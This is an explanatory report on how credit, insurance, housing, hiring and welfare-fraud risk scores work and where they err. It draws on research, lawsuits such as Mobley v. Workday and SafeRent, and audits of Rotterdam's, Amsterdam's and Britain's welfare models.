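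Few of these measures would help a driver. New York's notice and Seattle's ordinance apply to prices, not earnings. New York City's bill also makes limited exceptions for certain credit and insurance products, for which companies have long charged people different prices based on their files.

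## Scores for credit, insurance, housing and jobs

Maria's data can also affect whether she gets a loan, car insurance, a flat or a job. Researchers have measured errors in credit scores across millions of people, but much of the evidence of harm in the other three markets comes from lawsuits, which can be settled without a court deciding whether the allegations were true.

### How a credit score works

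When Maria applies for a loan in the US, the lender usually buys her credit score. A company such as FICO or VantageScore designs the formula, which uses her file at a credit bureau such as TransUnion. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) lists five components of the score: how many accounts she has, how far back her file goes, whether she has defaulted before, how much of her credit she uses, and how many types of account she has. The formula leaves out her ethnicity, which it cannot legally use, and her income, which lenders usually check separately.

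The model predicts the chance that she will default and converts it to a score:

score = a + b × log₂(chance of repaying / chance of default)

If a is 500 and b is 40 (both invented values), the score rises by 40 points each time the odds of repayment double. If the model gives Maria a 10% chance of default, her odds of repaying are 9 to 1 and her score is 627. If it gave her a 5% chance, her score would be 670. A lender that requires 650 would refuse her at 10% and accept her at 5%.

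Landlords, insurers and employers also use credit scores, so a mistake in Maria's credit file, such as a stranger's unpaid bill, can stop her from renting a flat as well as from getting a loan.

### Why short histories make scores less reliable

A score can be wrong about someone even if every entry in the file is right. Blattner and Nelson measured how often this happens to people who apply for mortgages. They used TransUnion credit reports on 50 million people, with names removed, joined to property records and a marketing company's data. They inferred who belonged to an ethnic minority from names and addresses, so their groups are estimates, although these correlated strongly with borrowers' own reports.

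Lenders never find out whether the people they turned down would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether applicants, including rejected ones, fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan, within two years.

The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. A possible cause was that the model had been trained mostly on people outside these groups. To test this, Blattner and Nelson built their own models with up to 219 features. They trained a separate model for each group, and also tried giving the groups equal weight in training. Neither change noticeably narrowed the gap.

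The files themselves explained much more:

| Credit file | AUC of the score |
|---|---|
| One or two accounts | 0.72 |
| 10 to 14 accounts | 0.85 |
| A past default of 90 days or more | 0.72 |
| No past default | 0.82 |

Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious default on file. Differences like these explained about half of the gap. Most of the rest was among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority and poorer applicants may have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict.

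To see how an unreliable score can cost someone a loan, suppose that a lender accepts people who it believes have less than a 5% chance of default. The average applicant has a 10% chance, and Maria's score implies 4%. A sensible lender averages the two and gives the score less weight if her file is short. With invented weights:

| Maria's file | Weight on her score | Lender's estimate | Decision |
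|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 90% | 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 10% = 4.6% | Accept |
| Short | 50% | 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 10% = 7% | Refuse |

The lender isn't prejudiced and sees the same score both times. It refuses Maria in the second case because it can't tell her apart from riskier people. (A lender with looser standards might make the opposite mistake and accept someone whose bad score it doesn't trust.)

Blattner and Nelson simulated lenders who reason this way. They estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half the gap in approval rates between disadvantaged applicants and others. Nobody has tried this in practice, so the figure depends on their model of lenders. The gap can also sustain itself, because someone who can't get a loan can't build the credit history that would make their next score more reliable.

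### Can other data fill the gap?

Lenders use the term *alternative data* for information from outside the usual credit file, such as rent payments, bank transactions, education and the type of phone someone uses. There is some evidence that adding this data helps when the problem is a short credit file.

Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied about 250,000 orders at a German online furniture shop that let customers pay after delivery. Ten simple traces, including the customer's device, email provider and time of purchase, predicted default with an AUC of about 0.70, compared with 0.68 for the credit bureau's score. Combining the traces with the score raised the AUC to 0.74. The traces also predicted default among customers who had no credit score.

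In the US, the online lender Upstart used education and job history as well as credit files. The CFPB reported in 2019 that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at average interest rates 16% lower. All the ethnic groups tested benefited. But Upstart ran the comparison itself, so the result is better evidence about its own model than about alternative data in general.

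Some data don't narrow the gap in accuracy between groups. Blattner and Nelson found no improvement when they gave their models records of payday loans, which are small, expensive loans often not reported to traditional credit bureaus. One likely reason is that people who take out payday loans have often fallen behind on ordinary debts too, so the new records mostly repeat what is already in the bureaus' files.

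A new model can therefore approve more people in every group and still make more mistakes about one group. Lenders that use alternative data can also penalise people for traits that have little to do with how they handle debt. An expensive phone probably predicts repayment partly because its owner has money, so a careful borrower with a cheap phone can get a worse score. European court rulings on the scoring companies SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet have strengthened people's right to ask what affected their scores.

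### General Motors and car insurance

Car insurers have long set prices by rough signs of risk, such as a driver's age and address. Data from connected cars gives them more direct evidence. The best-documented case of such data reaching insurers without drivers' knowledge involves General Motors (GM). According to a complaint that the FTC announced in January 2025, it worked like this:

1. GM encouraged buyers to sign up for OnStar, its connected-car service, and for a feature called Smart Driver, which it often presented as a way for them to assess their own driving. Some didn't know they had signed up.
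2. The car recorded speeding, hard braking, late-night driving and precise location, in some cases every three seconds.
3. GM sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, which put it in reports on individual drivers.
4. Insurers used the reports to set prices or refuse cover.

LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk bought driving data from GM and sold driving "scores" to insurers, according to *GM Sold Driving Locations, Parking & Driving Behavior Data* (2026).

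A 2024 New York Times investigation prompted the legal cases, according to Engadget's *GM agrees to pay $12.75 million to settle California lawsuit*. Kenn Dahl, one of the drivers in the investigation, said his premium had risen by 21%. His LexisNexis file listed 640 trips he or his wife had taken in six months, and an insurance agent told him the file was a factor. Another driver complained to GM, "you're making me pay more to my insurance company", according to the FTC.

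These accounts are good evidence that the data affected some people's premiums, but they don't show how many people paid more or how much of any increase the data caused. Car insurance prices were rising across the US at the time, so Dahl's premium would probably have risen anyway.

GM settled with the FTC, so no court ruled on the allegations. The final order, which the FTC approved in January 2026, bans GM for five years from giving drivers' location and behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' explicit consent before collecting data from their cars, except in cases such as emergencies, and must let them see their data and ask for its deletion.

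In May 2026, California reached a separate settlement, subject to court approval, under which GM must pay $12.75 million for selling data on hundreds of thousands of Californians. California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) calls this the largest penalty so far under the state's privacy law. *General Motors to Pay California $12.75 Million Over Consumer Data Violations* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the settlement concerned the sale of the data rather than higher premiums because the known premium increases were in other states. GM reportedly earned about $20 million from selling the data over four years. If that figure is right, one state's penalty is well over half of what GM earned, which could deter carmakers from selling such data as a sideline.

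There is a reasonable case for basing premiums on driving. A careful 19-year-old could pay less than others of the same age, instead of paying for their accidents. But the features are imperfect. If Maria works nights, she has to drive late, and someone who brakes hard may have avoided a child in the road. The secrecy also removed one of the main public safety benefits, since drivers who don't know an insurer is counting their hard braking have no financial reason to brake more gently.

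### Disparate impact

The main US lawsuits over housing and hiring scores rely on *disparate impact*, the rule that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court adopted the rule in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company had required high-school diplomas and test scores that excluded far more Black workers than white ones, without showing that the jobs called for them.

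Suppose a hiring tool passes 50 of 100 applicants under 40, and 30 of 100 applicants aged 40 or over. The older group's pass rate is 60% of the younger group's, and US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. This comparison tests for statistical parity, so it doesn't measure whether the tool's predictions were right.

But the applicants must also show which practice caused the gap. In a race case, the employer can then defend the practice as necessary for the job, and the applicants can reply that a fairer alternative would work just as well. In an age case, the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The rule suits scoring models because their features can disadvantage a group through proxies, even if the designers didn't intend it.

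The federal government has retreated from enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give such cases low priority, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, had supported the applicants in a case against the software company Workday. It has since deleted the guidance it cited in that case, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025).

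An executive order can't repeal laws passed by Congress, so people can still sue. But they have to pay for lawyers and experts and find the data themselves, which is especially hard for someone who has never seen the score. Some states have instead strengthened protections. Mills reports that Illinois now prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from defending themselves against a discrimination claim by saying they used an automated tool.

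### SafeRent and housing vouchers

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, tried to rent a flat with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays much of a low-income tenant's rent directly to the landlord. The building's management company turned her down because of a score from SafeRent, which screens tenants. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, a lawsuit filed in 2022, she and others alleged that the score counted debts unrelated to rent but ignored the voucher. They argued that this had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants, who are more likely to need vouchers and tend to have lower credit scores.

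A housing voucher matters because it reduces how much rent a landlord can lose. In an invented example, Ana pays her own rent of $1,500 and has a 10% chance of missing a month. Maria has a voucher that covers $1,100 of the same rent, so she pays $400, and she has a 30% chance of missing it. A score that predicts only missed payments, even with perfect accuracy, would rank Maria as three times the risk. But the landlord can expect to lose $150 a month on Ana and only $120 on Maria, so relying on the score would mean choosing the tenant with the higher expected loss.

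SafeRent argued that fair-housing law did not cover it because landlords make the decisions. In July 2023 the judge let the race discrimination claim against it go ahead, ruling that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. The judge did not decide whether they were true.

The case against SafeRent ended in a settlement of about $2.3 million, which the court approved in November 2024. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but agreed that, for five years, it would not recommend whether landlords should accept or decline applicants who use vouchers, unless an independent fair-housing organisation had validated the score. Landlords can still see applicants' credit histories and refuse them on that basis, but it is harder for them to justify refusing a voucher holder by citing a recommendation that ignored the voucher, which covers most of the rent. Because the case never reached trial, no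 court determined how well SafeRent's scores predicted unpaid rent.

### Workday and the hiring software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. Many large employers use Workday's software to collect and sort job applications. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) summarises his allegations. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and was rejected every time, once less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m. His CV includes a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and the degree could act as a proxy for both his race and his age.

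Workday says it only supplies software and that employers decide whom to hire. In January 2024 the court dismissed Mobley's first complaint because he hadn't adequately alleged that Workday was an employment agency, according to the law firm Proskauer. He then argued that a company becomes an employer's agent when the employer hands it a normal part of hiring, and that discrimination law covers agents too.

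Judge Rita Lin accepted this theory in July 2024. She imagined a supplier that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know this. The employers don't intend to discriminate, so nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the law covered the supplier. She also saw no reason to treat software differently from a person who reads CVs and decides which to reject.

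That reasoning seems right, and it addresses a general problem with data derivatives, because the company that computes a score can say it decided nothing, and its customer can plead ignorance of how the score worked. But at this stage the judge had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, including that employers had left rejections to the software. She did not allow his claim that Workday intended to discriminate, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

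One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills it extracts from a job advert and an application, then tells the employer whether the match is "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join Mobley's age claim. The judge said a "low" rating could count as denying someone a recommendation, in reply to Workday's argument that its software doesn't recommend anybody. More than 15,000 people have since joined the claim.

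The judge has mostly continued to side with the applicants. In March 2026 she confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. But she dismissed a disability claim by someone with cancer and asthma because the complaint didn't explain how the software could have detected either illness, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In June she allowed claims under California law to proceed, and in July she refused Workday an early appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

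In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent everyone affected by the alleged race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November Workday opposed this request and asked the judge to break up the group of 15,000. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

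If true, this is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, because it suggests that many of the rejections had other causes. But it doesn't show that the tools had no effect. According to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications, so most people would have been rejected or heard nothing even without the AI. To detect age discrimination, someone would have to compare how often older and younger applicants of similar ability advanced, both at employers that used the features and at those that didn't.

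The plaintiffs have not been able to do this. Workday says their expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections and did not analyse age because the data they obtained doesn't include it. Law360 reports that Workday has bias-testing data, but the court ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects it, so the plaintiffs can't see it. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The hearing on whether applicants can continue to sue as a group is set for 9 March 2027.

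### Experiments with language models

Researchers can test a language model more easily than a company's private hiring system, because they can give it the same CV under different names. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, randomly assigning names that suggested each applicant's sex and race. Among applicants with similar qualifications, the models scored women higher and Black men lower. At a given hiring threshold, these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

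Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a different pattern when they made the task more realistic by adding details such as a company description and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of women and Black candidates. Telling the models not to discriminate had worked in simpler tests but no longer worked here. The models also inferred race from clues such as a candidate's college, so deleting the name from a CV like Mobley's might not hide the candidate's race.

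Newer models have replaced the ones in both experiments, and neither experiment tested Workday's software. The two experiments also found opposite results on race, so an employer can't safely apply a fixed correction. It has to test its own model with the instructions and job adverts it uses.

Even a small bias could matter if many employers use the same model. Human recruiters who misjudge Maria don't all make the same mistake, so she may do better at the next company. If every company uses the same model with similar instructions, the model may make the same mistake about her each time.

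Employers may hesitate to run such tests because, as Bussing points out, the tests may reveal problems. Connecticut's new law gives employers a reason to test, since the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of bias testing when it reviews a complaint. The commission doesn't have to consider that evidence, so an employer that tests its tool and publishes a bad result is still taking a risk.

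## Risk scores for people on welfare

Outsiders rarely learn how companies calculate the scores that lenders, landlords and employers buy. They know more about the scores that welfare offices use, mainly because two Dutch cities let journalists examine theirs. A welfare office usually wants its scores to predict whose payments are wrong, so that it can check those people first.

### Inside Rotterdam's model

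From 2017 Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model built with the consultancy Accenture. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, spent two years obtaining the code, the list of features and finally the model. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts summarising it instead, but it had accidentally left real records, without names, in the code behind the charts.

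The system worked like this:

1. *Labels.* The city took people it had already investigated and labelled each one "fraud" or "no fraud". Honest mistakes also counted as fraud.
2. *Features.* It recorded 315 facts about each person. They included age, sex, language skills, days lived at the current address and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance.
3. *Training.* A program built 500 decision trees from these records, each with up to nine questions.
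4. *Score.* The trees together gave every current recipient a number between 0 and 1.
5. *Action.* Officials ranked recipients by score and referred the top tenth for investigation. On average they selected about 1,000 people a year.

Some of these people only had to send in documents. Investigators visited others at home and reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes to see who lived there.

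The method in step 3 is called *gradient boosting*. Suppose the first tree gives Ana a score of 0.5. Her investigation found nothing wrong, so the score is 0.5 too high. The program calculates this error for everyone and builds a second tree to predict the errors. Adding the second tree lowers Ana's score a little. A third tree corrects what remains, and so on 500 times. The result is often more accurate than a single tree, but no feature has a fixed weight that anyone can look up. The effect of a short stay at an address, for example, depends on the answers to many other questions.

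### Changing one characteristic at a time

To test the effect of a single characteristic, the journalists made two copies of the training data. They recorded everyone as a man in one copy and as a woman in the other, leaving the other 314 features unchanged. They then ran the model on both. Any difference between a person's two scores could come only from the recorded sex.

They also compared men and women as they were in the original data. The two tests measure different things, because the women in the data may also differ from the men in age, language skills and much else. In both tests, they counted the top 10% of scores as high risk.

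| Characteristic | People as they were | Only this characteristic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Flagged more often than men | 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as a man |
| Being a parent | Flagged at almost 1.7 times the average rate | Flagged at 1.09 times the average rate, with one child |
| Not having passed the city's Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely to be flagged |

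Parenthood itself made little difference. Parents scored higher mostly because of other features that often go with having children, such as having been in a relationship. Language, which about 20 features recorded in some way, mattered much more. When the journalists changed every feature that measured skill in Dutch, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has concluded that selecting people by language is indirect discrimination by origin.

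Small effects also added up. When the journalists gave everyone the characteristics of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they gave everyone the characteristics of a single Dutch man. This comparison is less realistic than the others because it changes several characteristics at once, and not all of the changes fit every person.

Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have foreseen the bias by comparing its own list of features with the history of Dutch welfare policy, which had long treated single and migrant mothers with suspicion. Reading the list would have taken almost no effort and should have raised concerns about language, but only running the model could show that language mattered far more than parenthood.

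### How accurate was it?

According to Rotterdam's internal documents, the model was 50% more accurate than picking people at random. When the city picked people at random, it found something wrong in about 21% of cases. If "accurate" here means the share of investigations that found something, the model's share would have been about 32%. In 1,000 investigations, the city would have found roughly 105 more wrong payments with the model than with a random draw, and about 680 people would have been investigated without anything wrong being found.

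Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the results for Lighthouse Reports, called this "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, since 105 extra cases are worth having, but random selection would have spread the burden evenly.

The training data helps explain the weak result. About half the people in it were labelled "fraud", a far higher share than among recipients in general. Some were included because of anonymous tips, and others because the city had investigated a whole group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. The model therefore learned partly from officials' choices about whom to investigate. Age was by far its most important feature, and young people scored higher, but the data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880.

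Rotterdam didn't release the labels, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. The journalists could show that the model flagged women more often, but not whether investigators found more wrong payments among the women it flagged. Nobody outside the city can therefore calculate false positive rates for men and women, or for people with good and poor Dutch. The tests also cover only the 2020 and 2021 version of the model, which the city retrained every year.

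Rotterdam put the system on hold in 2021, before the 2023 investigation that some accounts credit with ending it. The city said it had found similar bias itself, had changed the features four times and still could not remove it. The code included a test for unequal treatment of groups, which the city confirmed it had not used. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, adds that Rotterdam has given up on developing a better version. The model file and the city's own evaluations contradict the entry's statement that the algorithm did not process age, and they are better evidence.

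### Amsterdam's attempt to do it fairly

Amsterdam tried hard to avoid these mistakes. Caseworkers there read every application for welfare and send suspicious ones to investigators, who find nothing wrong more than half the time. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the job of flagging suspicious applications. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

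Smart Check used only 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It left out sex, nationality and age, and the designers tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. The city chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to the features. It sent anyone who scored above 0.56 for investigation. The city consulted its data protection officer, the consultancy Deloitte and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop some features, but in March 2022 it asked the city to end the whole experiment. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

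The city tested the first model without consequences for applicants. It later gave Lighthouse Reports the results by group, including the error rates that Rotterdam had withheld:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate (flagged, among those who needed no investigation) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate (needed no investigation, among those flagged) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
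| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |

A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate was much more likely to be flagged than a Dutch applicant in the same position. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Both can be true because the base rates differed. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this data deserved investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the data can't be typical of everyone who applied.

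The city chose to equalise the last row of the table, so that each group would bear the same burden of wrongful investigations. Even if it had met this standard, honest non-Dutch applicants would still have faced a higher risk of being flagged than honest Dutch ones. Suppose that, with the same applications, the city had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group. The wrongly flagged non-Dutch people would come from the 40% of their group who needed no investigation, and the Dutch ones from 53% of theirs. The false positive rate would therefore be 35% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones.

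### The correction and the pilot

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training, a technique called *reweighting*. Suppose the data has 100 people with Western nationality, of whom 40 deserved investigation, and 100 with non-Western nationality, of whom 60 did. The city could use these weights:

| Past case | Number of people | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
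| Western, deserved investigation | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, did not | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, deserved investigation | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, did not | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer helps to predict the label, so the model has less reason to use a proxy for it. (The numbers are invented, but Amsterdam changed the weights in the same directions.)

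On the test data, the correction made the share of people wrongly flagged almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. The gap in false discovery rates grew, as expected from the impossibility results described earlier. The correction also made things worse for full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing the model on one characteristic could still leave it unfair to people with a combination of characteristics, such as migrant women.

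In 2023 the city piloted the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reversed. The first model had wrongly flagged non-Dutch people and men more often, while the corrected one wrongly flagged Dutch people more often, and women 22% more often than men. Nobody has fully explained this. Some of it may be chance, since splitting 1,600 applications by sex or nationality and counting only the mistakes leaves fairly small numbers.

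In the pilot, Smart Check also led to more investigations than before, and its flags were about as likely to be right as the caseworkers' had been. More than half the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, so the model greatly overestimated how many real applications had problems. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold.

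In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project, although its manager had wanted another year to improve it. Groot Wassink later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The process was still biased after the city stopped the pilot. The city had also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few agencies do before introducing a model, and found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as the model had in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that going back to caseworkers was also a decision, and that it left their bias in place. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

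Berkers is right that the city held the model to a higher standard than its staff. But the model was meant to spare people needless investigations, and in the pilot it caused more of them. That would have been reason enough to stop even if the errors had fallen equally on everyone.

### France and Sweden

Few agencies have tested their models as thoroughly. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, scores recipients to decide whom to check. It confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. In October 2024, a group of organisations including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International challenged the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They argue that it discriminates against disabled people and people with low incomes. The case was still under way in June 2025.

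In Sweden, journalists obtained the kind of outcome data that was missing in Rotterdam. The country's social insurance agency used a model to select parents for checks when they claimed benefit for staying home with a sick child. In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published an analysis of past checks, some of which the agency had chosen at random. They found that the model wrongly flagged women, people with a foreign background and people on lower incomes more often. Amnesty called on the agency to stop using the system, which the agency maintained was lawful.

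### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the best-known welfare scandal involving an algorithm, most of the harm came after people had been selected. The Dutch tax authorities, which paid a childcare allowance, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and in 2021 the government resigned.

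The authorities chose some parents for investigation using a machine-learning model that considered income and whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The Dutch data protection authority criticised both the model and its use of nationality. Scoring foreign nationals as higher risk would have sent more of them to an official for checking. But Lighthouse Reports notes that it remains unclear how large a role the model played, and officials also found suspects without it. For example, they investigated parents as a group because they all used the same childminding agency.

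Officials and courts, not the model, determined what happened to a parent with an error in their file. They read the law as requiring parents to repay the entire allowance if they could not prove that they had paid their own share of the costs. Suppose Ana received €10,000 for the year and had to contribute €1,000 herself, but could prove only €600. The authorities could demand the full €10,000 because she could not account for the other €400. The highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing reading until 2019. Officials also classed many parents as having acted intentionally or with gross negligence, which usually meant they could not repay in affordable instalments.

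The tax authorities also kept a register of suspected fraud. According to van Schie and colleagues, it included notes that people had a "non-western appearance" or had donated to mosques. Someone must have written these notes, so part of the bias was in the records before any model used them.

Without the model, the authorities would have picked parents by other means, and the rule would still have ruined those parents. If they had kept the model but demanded only the missing €400, a false accusation would have done far less harm, though they would still have discriminated in choosing whom to check.

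### Harm without machine learning

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income people reported while on benefits with the income in their tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records gave only a yearly total, so the system divided that total by 26.

Suppose Ben earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The system averaged his earnings over the whole year. It assigned him A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which he earned nothing, and counted A$13,000 as undeclared income. People in his position then had to prove otherwise, often with payslips that were years old.

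In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on such averages was unlawful. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel". Anyone could check its method with a calculator, which shows that a transparent formula does not protect people if officials use it without legal authority and ignore its obvious errors.

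South Africa has had a similar dispute over its monthly grant for adults with no other means of support. The social security agency automatically checks applicants against government databases and their bank accounts. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the grant's rules unlawful. One allowed only online applications, and another counted almost any money paid into an applicant's account as income, even a gift from a relative. The government sought to appeal.

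### Britain's model for benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, usually wait weeks for their first payment. They can ask for an advance and repay it later. Since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to score these requests, and an employee approves or declines those with the highest risk scores.

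The design avoids some of Rotterdam's problems. DWP mixes the flagged requests with a randomly chosen control group, and the employee sees no score and doesn't know whether a request came from the model. This makes it harder for a flag to influence the employee's decision, which is later used to check whether the flag was right. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that the model finds fraud about three times as effectively as random selection. When an employee approves a flagged request, the money typically arrives one day later than it otherwise would.

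DWP also found that the model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but that employees rejected the same share of flagged requests from both groups. This is fair in the sense that a flag is equally likely to be right for either group, but it is unfair on the measure Amsterdam chose, because flagging more of a group with the same accuracy means wrongly flagging a larger share of that group. The result for age is worse on both measures, because the model flagged some older age groups more often than people aged 35 to 44, and those flags were less likely to be right.

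DWP said it would retrain the model but considered it reasonable to keep using it. The IMA (2026), a watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, has since said it is satisfied with the safeguards. The campaign group Big Brother Watch calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias" (*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*). Neither can establish whether the model is biased by sex, race or disability, because DWP measured none of these. Too few of the people flagged had answered the optional questions about them.

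The savings have been modest too. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports DWP's figure that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests for advances. DWP paid out 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. DWP says fraud on advances has fallen a great deal since 2020, but mostly because of its other controls. It has not said what the model cost.

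### What Britain says about its models

In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of these referrals were upheld, and what the rates were for different groups. DWP gave no numbers in its reply, published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). It said it does not use such models to "refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It listed Targeted Case Reviews, which check existing Universal Credit claims, among its measures against fraud and error, but did not connect them with AI.

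Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing an AI model to choose claims for those reviews. The department said the model would only help select cases, and staff would make all the decisions.

These statements don't strictly contradict each other. A test may not count as use, and a review is not a fraud investigation, although it can uncover fraud. The word "directly" may also exclude systems where an employee looks at the case first. Read this narrowly, the answer doesn't cover the advances model either, because it refers requests for early payment rather than claims. But the MP wanted to know whether models help decide whom DWP checks. They do for advances, and DWP was testing one for reviews within weeks of the answer.

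Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman whom DWP reviewed repeatedly over two years. DWP had been told that the distress of the first review led her to attempt suicide. It still began the next one less than three months after the first ended, although it is supposed to wait at least six. The first review concluded that she owed nearly £2,000, so it wasn't groundless, and there is no evidence that a model selected her. But her case shows why an agency can't assume an extra check is harmless just because a person makes the final decision.

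### Do the models reduce needless checks?

Welfare offices have good reason to check payments. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) says Britain's DWP overpaid an estimated £9.7 billion in 2025–26, or 6% of its spending on benefits other than the state pension. DWP classed about two-thirds of this as fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) accuses consultancies of exaggerating when they put fraud near 5% of benefit spending, since some national auditors estimate 0.2% to 0.4%. The British figure for fraud alone is 4.2%, so an estimate near 5% isn't absurd for Britain, though definitions differ and DWP counts a case as fraud when it suspects intent.

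Since no office can investigate everyone, a model that picked the right people would spare many others. The measured results are mixed:

| System | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Random selection | About 1.5 times as good |
| Amsterdam pilot | Caseworkers | About as accurate, with more investigations |
| British advances | Random selection | About 3 times as good |

Where experienced staff already choose cases, a model that beats random selection may still be no better than they are. Only Amsterdam compared its model with its staff, and the advantage seen in early tests disappeared in the pilot. The British result is the best evidence that such a model can work. But it concerns one narrow kind of fraud, and an honest applicant usually loses a day, so it is weak evidence about using a model to send investigators into people's homes.

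Supporters also argue that a model is more consistent than caseworkers, who may judge the same application differently. At any one time, a model does score identical data the same way, and this made it possible to measure the bias in Rotterdam's model. But a consistent model also repeats its mistakes, as hiring software does, and Rotterdam's scored every welfare recipient in the city.

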